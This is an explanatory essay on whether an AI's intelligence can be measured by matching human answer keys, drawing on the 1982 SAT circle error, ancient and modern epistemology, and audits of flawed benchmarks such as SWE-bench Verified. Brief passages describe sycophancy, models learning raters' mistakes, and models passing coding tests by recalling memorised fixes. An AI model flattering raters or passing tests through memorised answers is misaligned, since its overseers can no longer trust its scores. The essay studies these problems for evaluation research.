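# Can an AI's intelligence be judged by whether its answers match human beliefs?

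## How does judging an AI by human beliefs become circular?

People usually measure the intelligence of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by asking it questions and counting the answers it gets right. In most cases, people also decide which answers are right, and they can be mistaken. Philosophers and examiners have long known about this problem. It now affects AI research because some systems can answer questions that few people could, and the people marking those answers need to know what to do when the system contradicts them.

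On 1 May 1982, for example, about 300,000 American students took the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), which colleges use in admissions. One mathematics question showed two circles, A and B, with the radius of A one third that of B. Students had to say how many revolutions A makes as it rolls around B until its centre returns to its starting point. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) lists the options as 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9. The College Board, which sponsors the test, intended the answer to be 3. The correct answer is 4, so students who solved the problem correctly could not select their answer.

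The setters had reasoned that the circumference of B is three times that of A, so A would turn three times if it rolled along a straight line of that length. This is true, but A rolls along a curved path. Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* traces the rotation both to rolling along a length and to going once around an object, which adds one full turn whatever the object's size. A direct calculation also gives four turns. If A has radius *r*, then B has radius 3*r*, and the centre of A travels along a circle of radius 4*r*, a distance of 8π*r*. A circle that rolls without slipping turns once for every 2π*r* its centre travels, so A turns four times. Readers can check the extra turn by rolling one coin around another of the same size and watching it turn twice.

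Three high-school students in New York independently found the error and proved that the correct answer was missing. The College Board dropped the question and rescored the mathematics section. It told 3,000 colleges, which already had some of the results, to expect new ones within ten days. Education Week reported that most scores stayed the same and some moved by up to 10 points on the 200-to-800 scale. It was the fourth SAT error to become public within two years.

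### The argument, premise by premise

The example of the students and the College Board leads to a general argument about AI, in which the AI takes the students' place and the people who write its tests take the College Board's.

1. An AI's intelligence shows in the number of questions it answers correctly.
2. An answer counts as correct when the judges believe it.
3. The judges are sometimes wrong.

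So the score measures how far the AI agrees with its judges, which may differ from how much it knows.

4. Where the AI and the judges disagree, only a more intelligent being could say who is right.
5. Someone would have to establish that being's intelligence in the same way, by counting the answers that some judge believes.

So the judging never ends.

Here, a *judge* is the person, group or system that decides whether an answer counts as correct. Chip Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* illustrates the usual method with fraud detection. Professional analysts label each transaction in a set as fraudulent or legitimate. A model then classifies the same transactions, and the developers compare its answers with the analysts' labels. The labels serve as an *answer key*, the list of reference answers used to score a test. The developers can score the model without the analysts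 present, but each label is still an analyst's belief.

The judge can also be much harder to identify than a panel of analysts. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI, describes a "ground truth process" that decides whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false. This process could collect opinions from many groups, use AI tools, or take the form of a decentralised prediction market, in which people bet on what will turn out to be true. No individual would then be solely responsible for the verdict. Spreading the judgment may well improve it, but the AI's score would still consist of verdicts that can be wrong.

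The words "counts as" in premise 2 matter. If the premise said instead that an answer *is* correct when the judges believe it, the judges could never be wrong. Premise 3 would then be false by definition, and the correct answer in 1982 would have been 3 until the College Board changed its mind. The argument therefore needs a fact about the circles that holds whatever the College Board believes. Anyone who accepts such facts has to distinguish two quantities. The *match rate* is the share of questions on which the AI's answer equals the judge's answer or the answer key. *Accuracy* is the share on which the AI's answer is correct, whether or not anyone knows it.

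With the circles, where the true answer is 4, the two can part company in several ways (the table treats the question as an open one, so that any number is a possible reply):

| Judge's answer | AI's answer | Does it match? | Is it correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | No | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | No | No |

If a judge mistakenly believes the answer to a problem is 3, an AI that answers 4 and an AI that answers 6 will both be marked wrong, even though one of them is correct. An AI that also answers 3 gets full credit, and because it agrees with the judge, nobody has a reason to recheck the answer.

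Wrong entries in a test's answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose the key to a 100-question test has five wrong entries. A system that always gives the key's answer gets a perfect score, though only 95% of its answers are correct. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95% and ranks second. A system's score and its accuracy can differ by no more than the share of wrong entries, here five percentage points, because matching the key and being correct are the same wherever the key is right. But the people using the test don't know that share, and to learn it they would have to find wrong entries that the key's writers believed were right. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, have turned out to contain such entries too.

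Some researchers want developers to report the two quantities separately. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting the results of AI tests, asks developers how they define correctness for a task, how they check it, and how it relates to "any ground truth which exists". This wording allows for tasks that have no ground truth. The scheme also asks developers who use an AI judge how they tested its reliability or bias against independent checks.

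### The circle and the regress

A *disputed answer* is an AI's answer that differs from the judge's own. *The circle* is scoring disputed answers by the judge's beliefs, which assumes that the judge is right about the questions in dispute. The College Board would have made the same assumption if it had replied to the three students by showing them the answer sheet. Such sheets are usually right, and this one might have been, but showing it again would have given no further reason to believe the answer was 3.

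This much follows from premises 1 to 3 and needs only one AI and one judge. Premises 4 and 5 add other judges, and with them the *regress of judges*, in which a more intelligent judge must certify each judge's competence. Huyen compares people evaluating a system that outperforms them to a student marking the teacher's solution. She also recalls the reception of OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024. The mathematician Terence Tao likened working with it to working with a mediocre graduate student, and guessed that it might take only one or two more versions to reach the level of a competent one. People joked that if assessing the models already took the brightest human minds, nobody would be qualified to assess the next ones.

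Bringing in a better examiner, such as a stronger AI, doesn't remove the circularity. We would presumably know that this AI is stronger from its test scores, but somebody marked those tests, and their judgment would need checking too. Ancient philosophers discussed a closely related problem, known as the problem of the criterion.

The circle and the regress are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. If a judge never erred, the match rate against that judge's beliefs would equal accuracy, so scoring by them would do no harm. But people would still need to verify that the judge never errs, so the regress would remain. If disputed answers could instead be settled without a more intelligent being, the chain of judges would never begin, but a score against an unexamined answer key would still measure only how often answers match the key.

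A method of that second sort is an *independent check*, a way to settle an answer without relying on the judge's prior belief about it or on the AI's reputation. Rolling the coins is one example. Some questions have *verification asymmetry*, meaning that a proposed answer is far easier to check than to find, so independent checks on them take little effort. For example, it takes some patience to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but only a moment to check that 83 times 97 is 8,051.

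Adding more judges of the same kind helps little if they all make the same mistake. A hundred people who all compare the circumferences will all answer 3, and their agreement is little better evidence than one person's opinion. Mistakes that several judges or models make on the same questions and in the same direction are called *correlated errors*. The AI can also learn the judges' mistakes. If its raters reward the answer 3, it may learn to answer 3. An AI's tendency to say what its user or rater already believes is called *sycophancy*.

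Research on *scalable oversight* looks for methods that would let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a set of slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Qiu, Carroll and Allen put the same SAT question about circles to their audience. They then ask how someone who cannot evaluate the answers could pick out the correct one from those the audience gave.

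### Why the question has become practical

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked how people could evaluate models if they became superhuman at reasoning or decision-making, since humans would then be "poor proxies for ground truth". Their tests covered chess positions, forecasts of future events and legal judgments, where it is hard to say which decision is correct.

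*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that "superhuman" could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or all of humanity working together. It finds no entirely satisfactory way to evaluate a system that is superhuman in the last sense. The argument about judges needs only a weaker sense, in which a *superhuman* system is more accurate or more successful than the best humans at a stated task. Because this definition applies to one task at a time, a system can be superhuman at chess and still be very bad at contract law.

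By September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that his company's models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". He sells the models, so his word alone should not count for much, but the history of the tests also suggests this. Huyen notes that models reached the top score on GLUE, a language benchmark, within a year of its release in 2018. By 2024, a harder version had largely replaced MMLU, a 2020 test that many developers relied on. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, observes that language models now get perfect scores on the hardest mathematics and programming contests that people enter, and worries about superhuman skill in fields where answers are harder to check.

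When an AI's answers match nearly all of a test's answer key, each remaining mismatch may be an error by the AI or an error in the key, but the AI loses marks either way. A system that knew more than the people who wrote the key could not show it through its score, because the maximum is 100%, and if the key contains errors, the system can reach 100% only by repeating them.

Money has also depended on such judgments. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and for years a clause in the company's agreement with Microsoft, its largest partner, tied commercial rights to the arrival of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), follows the clause through its versions. According to press reports from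 December 2024, a 2023 agreement equated AGI with systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. An accountant could check whether that threshold had been met, but profit is a strange measure of intelligence.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to new terms, which Microsoft (2025) published in summary. An independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. The summary gave no test for the panel to apply. Three weeks later, Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts would decide. Premise 2 had in effect become a contract term, because for the purposes of payment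 AGI would arrive when the panel believed it had.

That arrangement lasted about six months. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the clause is gone. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, adds that no independent panel remains to declare that AGI has been reached. People still declare it without a panel. When OpenAI released a new model in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace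 of AI* (2026).

The demand for a measure has since moved from contracts to safety. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* describes his chosen measure, *perplexity*, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It is attractive here because no judge has to mark an answer as correct. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites researchers at Google DeepMind who say that a good score does not prove accuracy. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi (2026) welcomes the figures but notes that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three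 years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on 30 November, calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They want to limit how capable AI may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that the laboratories complied.

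## How have philosophers treated the same problem with human experts?

The best-known ancient statement of the problem comes from the sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*. He belonged to the Pyrrhonian school, whose members tried to match every argument they met with an equally good opposing one, and then suspended judgement. His argument against having a *criterion*, meaning a standard for deciding what to accept as real, runs as follows.

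1. People disagree about what is true, and they need a criterion to settle their disagreements.
2. They also disagree about which criterion is right.
3. Anyone who defends a criterion by appealing to that same criterion argues in a circle.
4. Anyone who defends it by a second criterion must defend the second by a third, and so on without end.
5. Anyone who simply assumes a criterion gives an opponent an equal right to assume a different one.
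6. So nobody can show that their criterion is the right one, and the reasonable course is to suspend judgement.

The first book of Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* describes five "modes" that later sceptics used against claims of every kind. Three of them are circular reasoning, endless regress and bare assumption. One of his examples of conflicting appearances is a tower that looks round from a distance and square from close up. If two people disagree about its shape, another look gives them only one more perception, which needs confirming like the others. They could reason about distance and eyesight instead, but people dispute reasoning too. Supporting that reasoning with more reasoning begins a regress, and supporting it with what they have seen is circular.

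Sextus gives three reasons for ruling out assumptions, though this may seem unfair because everybody has to start somewhere. He says that a person who assumes something true makes it look suspicious by not proving it. If the assumption is false, whatever the person bases on it is unsound. And if assuming a thing helped to establish it, people could simply assume the conclusion they wanted.

He also applied the argument to judges, in a passage that the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap reproduces. He asks whether a judge has approved the criterion. If nobody has, there is no reason to trust it, and if somebody has, that approval needs approval too. This is the regress of judges, except that it doesn't require each judge to be more intelligent than the last.

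Vlasits explains in *Pyrrhonism and the Dialectical Methods* that Sextus suspended judgement about whether there is a criterion, because denying it would have been another claim in need of proof. Sextus also admitted that the modes might be unsound. He thought sceptics could still act by going along with appearances, customs and the teaching of the practical arts. A sceptic with a fever could presumably still send for a doctor, provided he did not claim that the doctor had knowledge.

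### Chisholm's three responses

Philosophers today discuss the problem mainly because of the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who returned to it repeatedly in the late twentieth century. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* states the general problem as two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell? Answering either one seems to require answering the other first. Someone could have a complete theory of what truth is and still be unable to answer either question.

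Suppose a cook has an unfamiliar kitchen scale and a bag of flour. She can test the scale if she knows the bag weighs a kilogram, or weigh the bag if she knows the scale is accurate. If she knows neither, a reading of 1.1 kilograms could mean a heavy bag or an inaccurate scale.

Chisholm thought there were only three ways to respond. One of them, *particularism*, starts from particular things we think we know and works out a criterion from them, as the cook does when she trusts the bag. But particularists can't give a reason for their starting points without giving up the position, because that reason would then be the real starting point.

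*Methodism* is the approach of starting from a criterion and accepting whatever meets it. Chisholm objected that such a criterion would be "very broad and far-reaching and at the same time completely arbitrary". The criterion may also exclude most of what people ordinarily think they know. For example, someone who accepts only what is certain will have almost no beliefs about the world outside their own mind.

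*Scepticism*, Chisholm's remaining option, holds that we can't answer either question without first answering the other, and so can't answer either. Accepting this means giving up all our knowledge, and Chisholm argued that the sceptic still has to assume that neither question can be answered independently. This objection seems fair against a sceptic who asserts that knowledge is impossible, but it is less clear that it works against Sextus, who didn't assert that. The philosopher Robert Amico has argued that Chisholm was wrong to think he was discussing the same problem as Sextus.

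Chisholm chose particularism because "we do know many things, after all". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this seems only to restate the particularist's assumption. Amico objected that Chisholm gave no good independent reasons for rejecting the other two responses or for preferring his own. Chisholm replied that a particularist can at least go on to give a reasonable account of knowledge. He said the problem itself "has no solution", and he allowed that somebody might one day find a better form of methodism.

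Other philosophers have tried to revise both answers together. In *reflective equilibrium*, people start with the beliefs and methods they have and adjust them until they find the set that gives the best overall explanation. If the cook weighs four more one-kilogram bags and the scale shows 1.0 for each, she will probably conclude that the first bag was too full. But beliefs that fit together well can still be false. The factory might have underfilled the other four bags, and the scale might read high.

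### When is an endless regress harmless?

Sextus assumes that an endless chain of proofs proves nothing, but some endless chains are harmless. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and it is true that this is true, and so on forever. We can know that it is raining without working through the series, because the rain doesn't depend on these further truths, which all depend on it.

A regress is *vicious* if it stops a theory from doing its job. This can happen, for example, when each member of the chain can pass on only what it has received from the next. Suppose a man has a bag of sugar because he borrowed it from his neighbour, who borrowed it from her neighbour, and so on. Each loan explains how one person got the sugar. But if everybody in the line only borrowed it, nothing explains why there was any sugar to borrow.

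The regress of judges is vicious, like the line of borrowers, if every judge's approval is worth something only because a better judge approved of her. But if a judge learned her trade by practice and there is evidence that she learned it well, we can rely on her without first finding a better judge. Asking who checked the evidence, and then who checked the checker, may turn up mistakes, but her competence doesn't depend on whether we have answered those questions.

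A philosopher who demands a complete justification won't accept this, because the evidence needs justifying too. *Foundationalists* answer that some beliefs are justified without support from others. Aristotle held that not all knowledge comes from demonstration. *Coherentists* say that beliefs support one another as a network, and *infinitists* say that the chain of justification never ends but that this doesn't prevent beliefs from being justified. People choosing a doctor can usually settle for some evidence about the doctor besides other doctors' opinions.

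### Telling a doctor from a quack

Plato doubted that a patient could get such evidence. In the *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates questions Critias, who has defined temperance as a "science of science", or knowledge of what one knows and doesn't know. Socrates grants that this knowledge would be a great benefit if people could have it, because they could leave every task to those who understood it, and a house or state run this way would be free of error. He then asks whether someone who had this knowledge but knew no medicine could tell a real doctor from a pretender.

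Socrates says an examiner would have to question a doctor about health and disease, which are the doctor's subject, rather than about knowledge in general. The examiner would have to look at cases of illness and find out whether the doctor's statements about them were true and his treatment right, which nobody could do without knowing medicine. So only a doctor can examine a doctor, and knowledge about knowledge adds nothing unless the examiner also knows medicine. Socrates concludes that people can recognise only a "fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can". Patients would therefore have to ask one doctor about another, and would first need some way to recognise the doctor they were asking.

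The argument is weakest where Socrates says that only a doctor can tell whether the treatment was right. A layman who doesn't know why a treatment should work can still see that the patient is out of bed. Socrates makes a similar point in another of Plato's dialogues, the *Theaetetus*, against Protagoras's view that each person is the measure of what is true. Even if everyone were right about how things seem to them now, their predictions could conflict. If a patient expects a fever and his doctor does not, they can't both be right, and within days they will know whose judgement was better.

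### Goldman's novice and two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reasons for trusting one of two experts who contradict each other, a question he traces back to Plato's *Charmides*. The novice lacks the time, money or ability to learn the subject. A scientist can assess a colleague by comparing the colleague's views with her own, but the novice has no views on the subject that she trusts. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that laypeople's reliance on experts is necessarily blind.

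Goldman disagrees. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. Similarly, a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have her own reasons to think the expert's are good.

Goldman defines an expert by truth instead of reputation. Experts hold more true beliefs in their field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people, and they can use what they know to answer new questions correctly. Being slightly less wrong than everybody else is not enough. By this definition, a whole profession could have a reputation for expertise and lack it. Goldman cites a study by Robyn Dawes that raised this doubt about mental health professionals, despite their credentials.

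He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- the number of other experts who agree with each of them;
- assessments by "meta-experts", including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

A novice will find it hard to judge the experts' arguments directly, because many of the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that she can't tell whether they are true. But she can watch the debate. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. Goldman treats this only as an indication, and he puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce those without knowing much.

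The number of people who agree can badly mislead a novice about whether they are right. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is right 80% of the time, so is every follower, and a novice who checked each follower's reliability separately would find a large group of apparently competent people agreeing. But the agreement of a thousand followers gives her no more evidence than the guru's opinion alone.

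He shows this with Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change a belief. Let *H* be the claim in dispute, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. The weight of their agreement is the probability that both would believe *H* if it were true, divided by the probability that both would believe it if it were false. This equals

[P(X believes *H*, if *H* is true) ÷ P(X believes *H*, if *H* is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if *H* is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if *H* is false)].

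The first bracket is the weight of X's opinion alone, and the second is the weight Y adds. Suppose that X believes *H* with probability 80% if it is true and 20% if it is false. The first bracket is then 4, and a novice who began with even odds should become 80% confident. If Y is equally reliable and independently reaches the same view, the second bracket is also 4, the product is 16, and her confidence should rise to about 94%. If Y blindly follows X, Y is certain to agree whether *H* is true or false, so the second bracket is 1 and she should stay at 80%.

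This can happen even if Y isn't a perfect copy of X. If Y agrees with X 40% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the second bracket is still 1. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would have caught some of X's mistakes. Goldman thinks Y might do this by running a separate experiment, or by examining X's reasons critically before accepting them. He says a novice need not side with creationists even if they outnumber evolutionary scientists, because he assumes creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

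Credentials have the same weakness, because the people who award them must judge that a candidate accepts what they consider the field's basic facts and methods. If these are wrong, a degree may show only that the candidate learned them.

A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This is a good reason to ask who paid for a study, though it doesn't prove that the money distorted the results, since companies may fund trials of drugs they already expect to do well. A bias shared by everyone in a field is much harder for an outsider to notice, because there may be no unbiased expert to compare the others with.

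### The eclipse and other track records

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. But at first it seems that she can't use it, because to count how often the expert has been right, she would need to know the answers she relies on the expert for.

His solution is that an esoteric statement can later become one that anybody can check. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, few people besides astronomers could do more than guess whether it was true. On the day itself, anybody in the streets of Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. If one person's predictions of this kind keep coming true, novices can conclude that she has special knowledge without learning how she makes them. Novices can judge repairs and medical treatments in the same way. A driver who has no idea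 why his car won't start can tell when a mechanic has fixed it.

This also answers the *Charmides*. Socrates was right that a layman can't follow a doctor's reasoning, but the layman can count how many of the doctor's patients recover. Preferably, he would compare them with similar untreated patients, since some people recover without treatment.

Lucky guessers can be mistaken for experts when questions have few possible answers. If 1,024 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all ten right. Goldman points out that many experts face questions with far more possible answers. A doctor has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon had to find a sequence of steps that worked among indefinitely many that did not. Guessing is unlikely to succeed in either case.

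A few experts with proven records can also vouch for others. Their students probably acquire some of the same knowledge, and their assessments of colleagues deserve some weight. The chain of judges then starts with someone who earned trust through events that outsiders could observe. Each further link is weaker, though, because a brilliant surgeon may be a poor teacher or a lenient examiner.

Goldman doesn't claim that his tests work for every novice. A juror can't leave the courtroom to research the past performance of two expert witnesses, and many experts have no record that anyone could check. He calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed, a cause for neither elation nor gloom". Some philosophers are more pessimistic and object that applying his tests well already takes expertise. They have a point even about track records, since a novice in an unfamiliar subject might not realise that an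 expert's correct predictions were as easy as predicting that the sun will rise.

### Thermometers and gravitational waves

The makers of the first thermometers could not check their readings by observing the true temperature directly, as astronomers can check a prediction by observing an eclipse. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang has studied how they dealt with this problem. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. To test that, an experimenter would have to compare the mercury's volume with the true temperature. That would require a thermometer already known to be accurate, and nobody had one.

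In Chang's account, people first judged temperature by their own sense of hot and cold. This sense was crude, but it was good enough to show that a column of liquid generally rose when things felt warmer, which gave people some reason to trust the thermometer. The thermometer then turned out to be more consistent than their sense. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermometer gives one reading. People came to trust the thermometer over their hands in such cases, although they had first trusted it because it generally agreed with what they felt.

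Chang calls this process of repeated correction *epistemic iteration*. It avoids vicious circularity because the early users never had to assume that sensation was always right. They relied on it where it was clearest, and would have thrown out a thermometer that showed fire to be colder than ice. The process is also a counterexample to the idea that only a better judge can certify a judge, since people used sensation to certify thermometers that were more accurate than sensation. It doesn't guarantee truth, however, because instruments can agree with one another and with rough sensation and still share a small error.

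The sociologist Harry Collins argued that scientists working on a new phenomenon may have no starting point as dependable as the feeling of heat. His main case was the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built their own detectors and found nothing convincing. Either Weber was wrong or their detectors were not good enough. To tell whether a detector was good, the physicists had to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and to find that out they needed a good detector.

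Collins called this the *experimenters' regress*. He concluded that the experiments alone could not have ended the dispute, and that physicists ended it partly by agreeing on whose experiments to count as competent. Most physicists rejected Weber's claims.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, replied that they had good reasons to. They could feed artificial pulses of known energy into a detector and see whether it registered them, without knowing whether gravitational waves existed. Weber's critics did well on this test, and his way of analysing the data did worse. Weber had also reported signals arriving at two detectors at the same time, but he had made a mistake about time zones, and the recordings he compared were hours apart.

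Collins replied to the argument from pulses that such a test assumes the artificial pulses resemble the real waves closely enough, which somebody in Weber's position could deny. This is a real gap in the argument, but it leaves much less to dispute than there was originally. The reply also doesn't apply to the time-zone error, since Weber's comparison was mistaken whether or not there were any waves to detect.

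## What does a score against a human answer key measure?

People who write a test for AI can seldom check their answer key against something already known, the way physicists could test a gravitational-wave detector with pulses of known energy. When an AI scores 90%, they can't tell from the score alone whether the AI or the key is wrong on the other 10%. Some arithmetic helps if we make an assumption about how the mistakes are distributed.

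### The match rate as a formula

Suppose a multiple-choice test has *n* options for each question, exactly one of them correct. Let *a* be the share of questions the AI answers correctly and *k* the share of the key's entries that are correct. Assume that the AI's mistakes are independent of the key's, and that when the AI is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options.

The AI and the key can then match in two ways. Both can be right, which has probability *ak*. Or both can be wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*), and in that case there is one chance in *n* − 1 that the AI has picked the same wrong option as the key. So

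match rate = *ak* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*)/(*n* − 1).

Suppose a test has four options per question and a key that is 90% accurate. The table gives the scores of three AIs.

| AI | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the key | 90% | about 81% |
| Holds every belief of the key's authors | 90% | 100% |

The formula gives the first two scores. It doesn't apply to the third AI, which makes the same mistakes as the key and therefore scores higher than the AI that is always right.

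If errors are independent, a faulty key does only limited damage. In this example, the match rate is 3.3% plus 0.867 times the AI's accuracy. Every AI that does better than guessing therefore scores below its true accuracy, and the gaps between AIs shrink a little. But a more accurate AI can still expect a higher score, as it can with any key that is better than random guessing. Anyone who knew *k* could correct for the key's errors, and would conclude that an AI with a score of 85% was about 94% accurate. Where the AI has to write its own answer, such as a large number, it will rarely match a wrong answer in the key by chance, so the match rate is close to *ak*.

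But people and models tend to be wrong about the same things. The 3 in the SAT question was an easy mistake to make, and an AI that learned mathematics from what people have written might well make it too. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes a more direct way for an AI to pick up the key's errors. The paper reports errors in the keys of popular language tests, including SuperGLUE, where the best systems had beaten the human baseline on six of ten tasks. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the answer in the key is TRUE. A person who reads the passage carefully will lose the mark, but a system trained on many other examples from the same dataset may gain it by using patterns that predict the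 key's answer without any support from the passage.

An AI can outscore a more accurate one without sharing all of the key's mistakes. Suppose again that 10% of the key's entries are wrong. A system that is always right scores 90%. Another system gets 95% of the correctly keyed questions right and gives the key's wrong answer on 80% of the others. It scores 93.5%, although at most 87.5% of its answers are right.

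### Why harder tests can have worse keys

A test stops being useful for comparing systems once they all get nearly everything right. Some test makers therefore try each question on current models and keep only the ones the models miss. This makes the test harder, but it can also keep questions whose answer key is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as missing them.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions (3%) have wrong keys, and a test keeps only the questions on which a model's answer differs from the key. A model that is 85% accurate misses about 146 of the 970 correctly keyed questions, so those stay in. If it never happens to give a wrong key's answer, all 30 badly keyed questions stay in too. The finished test has about 176 questions, and 17% of them have wrong keys.

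In general, if a share *w* of the original keys is wrong and the filtering model has accuracy *f*, the share of wrong keys among the surviving questions is

*w* / [*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)].

The share of faulty questions rises as the filtering model gets more accurate. In the example, it reaches 38% with a model that is 95% accurate and 76% with one that is 99% accurate. A model that never made a mistake would leave only faulty questions. The share is lower if the model shares some of the answer key's errors. If the 85% accurate model gives the key's wrong answer to half of the faulty questions, only 15 of them survive, and they make up about 9% of the test.

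This may have happened to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a well-known benchmark of 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge, written by experts in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using its agent Crow and independent experts. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. Ríos blames the selection rule, which the benchmark's makers designed to yield questions that the leading models of the time would fail.

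The selection rule could account for an error rate this high. If the filtering models had been 85% accurate on the submitted questions, an error rate of just under 6% among those questions would have been enough to produce it. Hurried checking probably contributed too. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the benchmark's experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

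FutureHouse settled the disputes by consulting published papers. Papers also express human beliefs, though their authors had to give evidence for them. A specialist writing a question at the edge of her field may know something that isn't yet in the literature, so a contradicted answer isn't always wrong. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, later did its own check and got 18%, or 25% when it counted its experts' disagreements differently.

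### Audits of coding and mathematics tests

In many coding tests, the answer key is a program that checks the model's code. SWE-bench takes resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write its own repair. It passes if its code satisfies hidden tests that accompanied the original human repair.

Some of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems. It published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently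 in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaws they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

The audit found flaws in 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 problems it left out may contain more. The percentage is higher among the audited problems because of the filtering effect, since the auditors looked only at problems on which a good model had failed.

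In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests would run only if the repair contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. In another 26, the tests covered work that the description hadn't asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the description covered only one of them. An engineer can identify flaws like these by comparing the tests with the description, even if the model is the better programmer. Still, three engineers per problem had missed them in 2024, which is discouraging. OpenAI decided where to look for them based on which problems the models repeatedly failed.

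Some of the models' successes were suspicious as well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software introduced this parameter. OpenAI then found that, for some tasks, models from three companies could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. So a model can match even an unfair answer key if it saw the answers in training.

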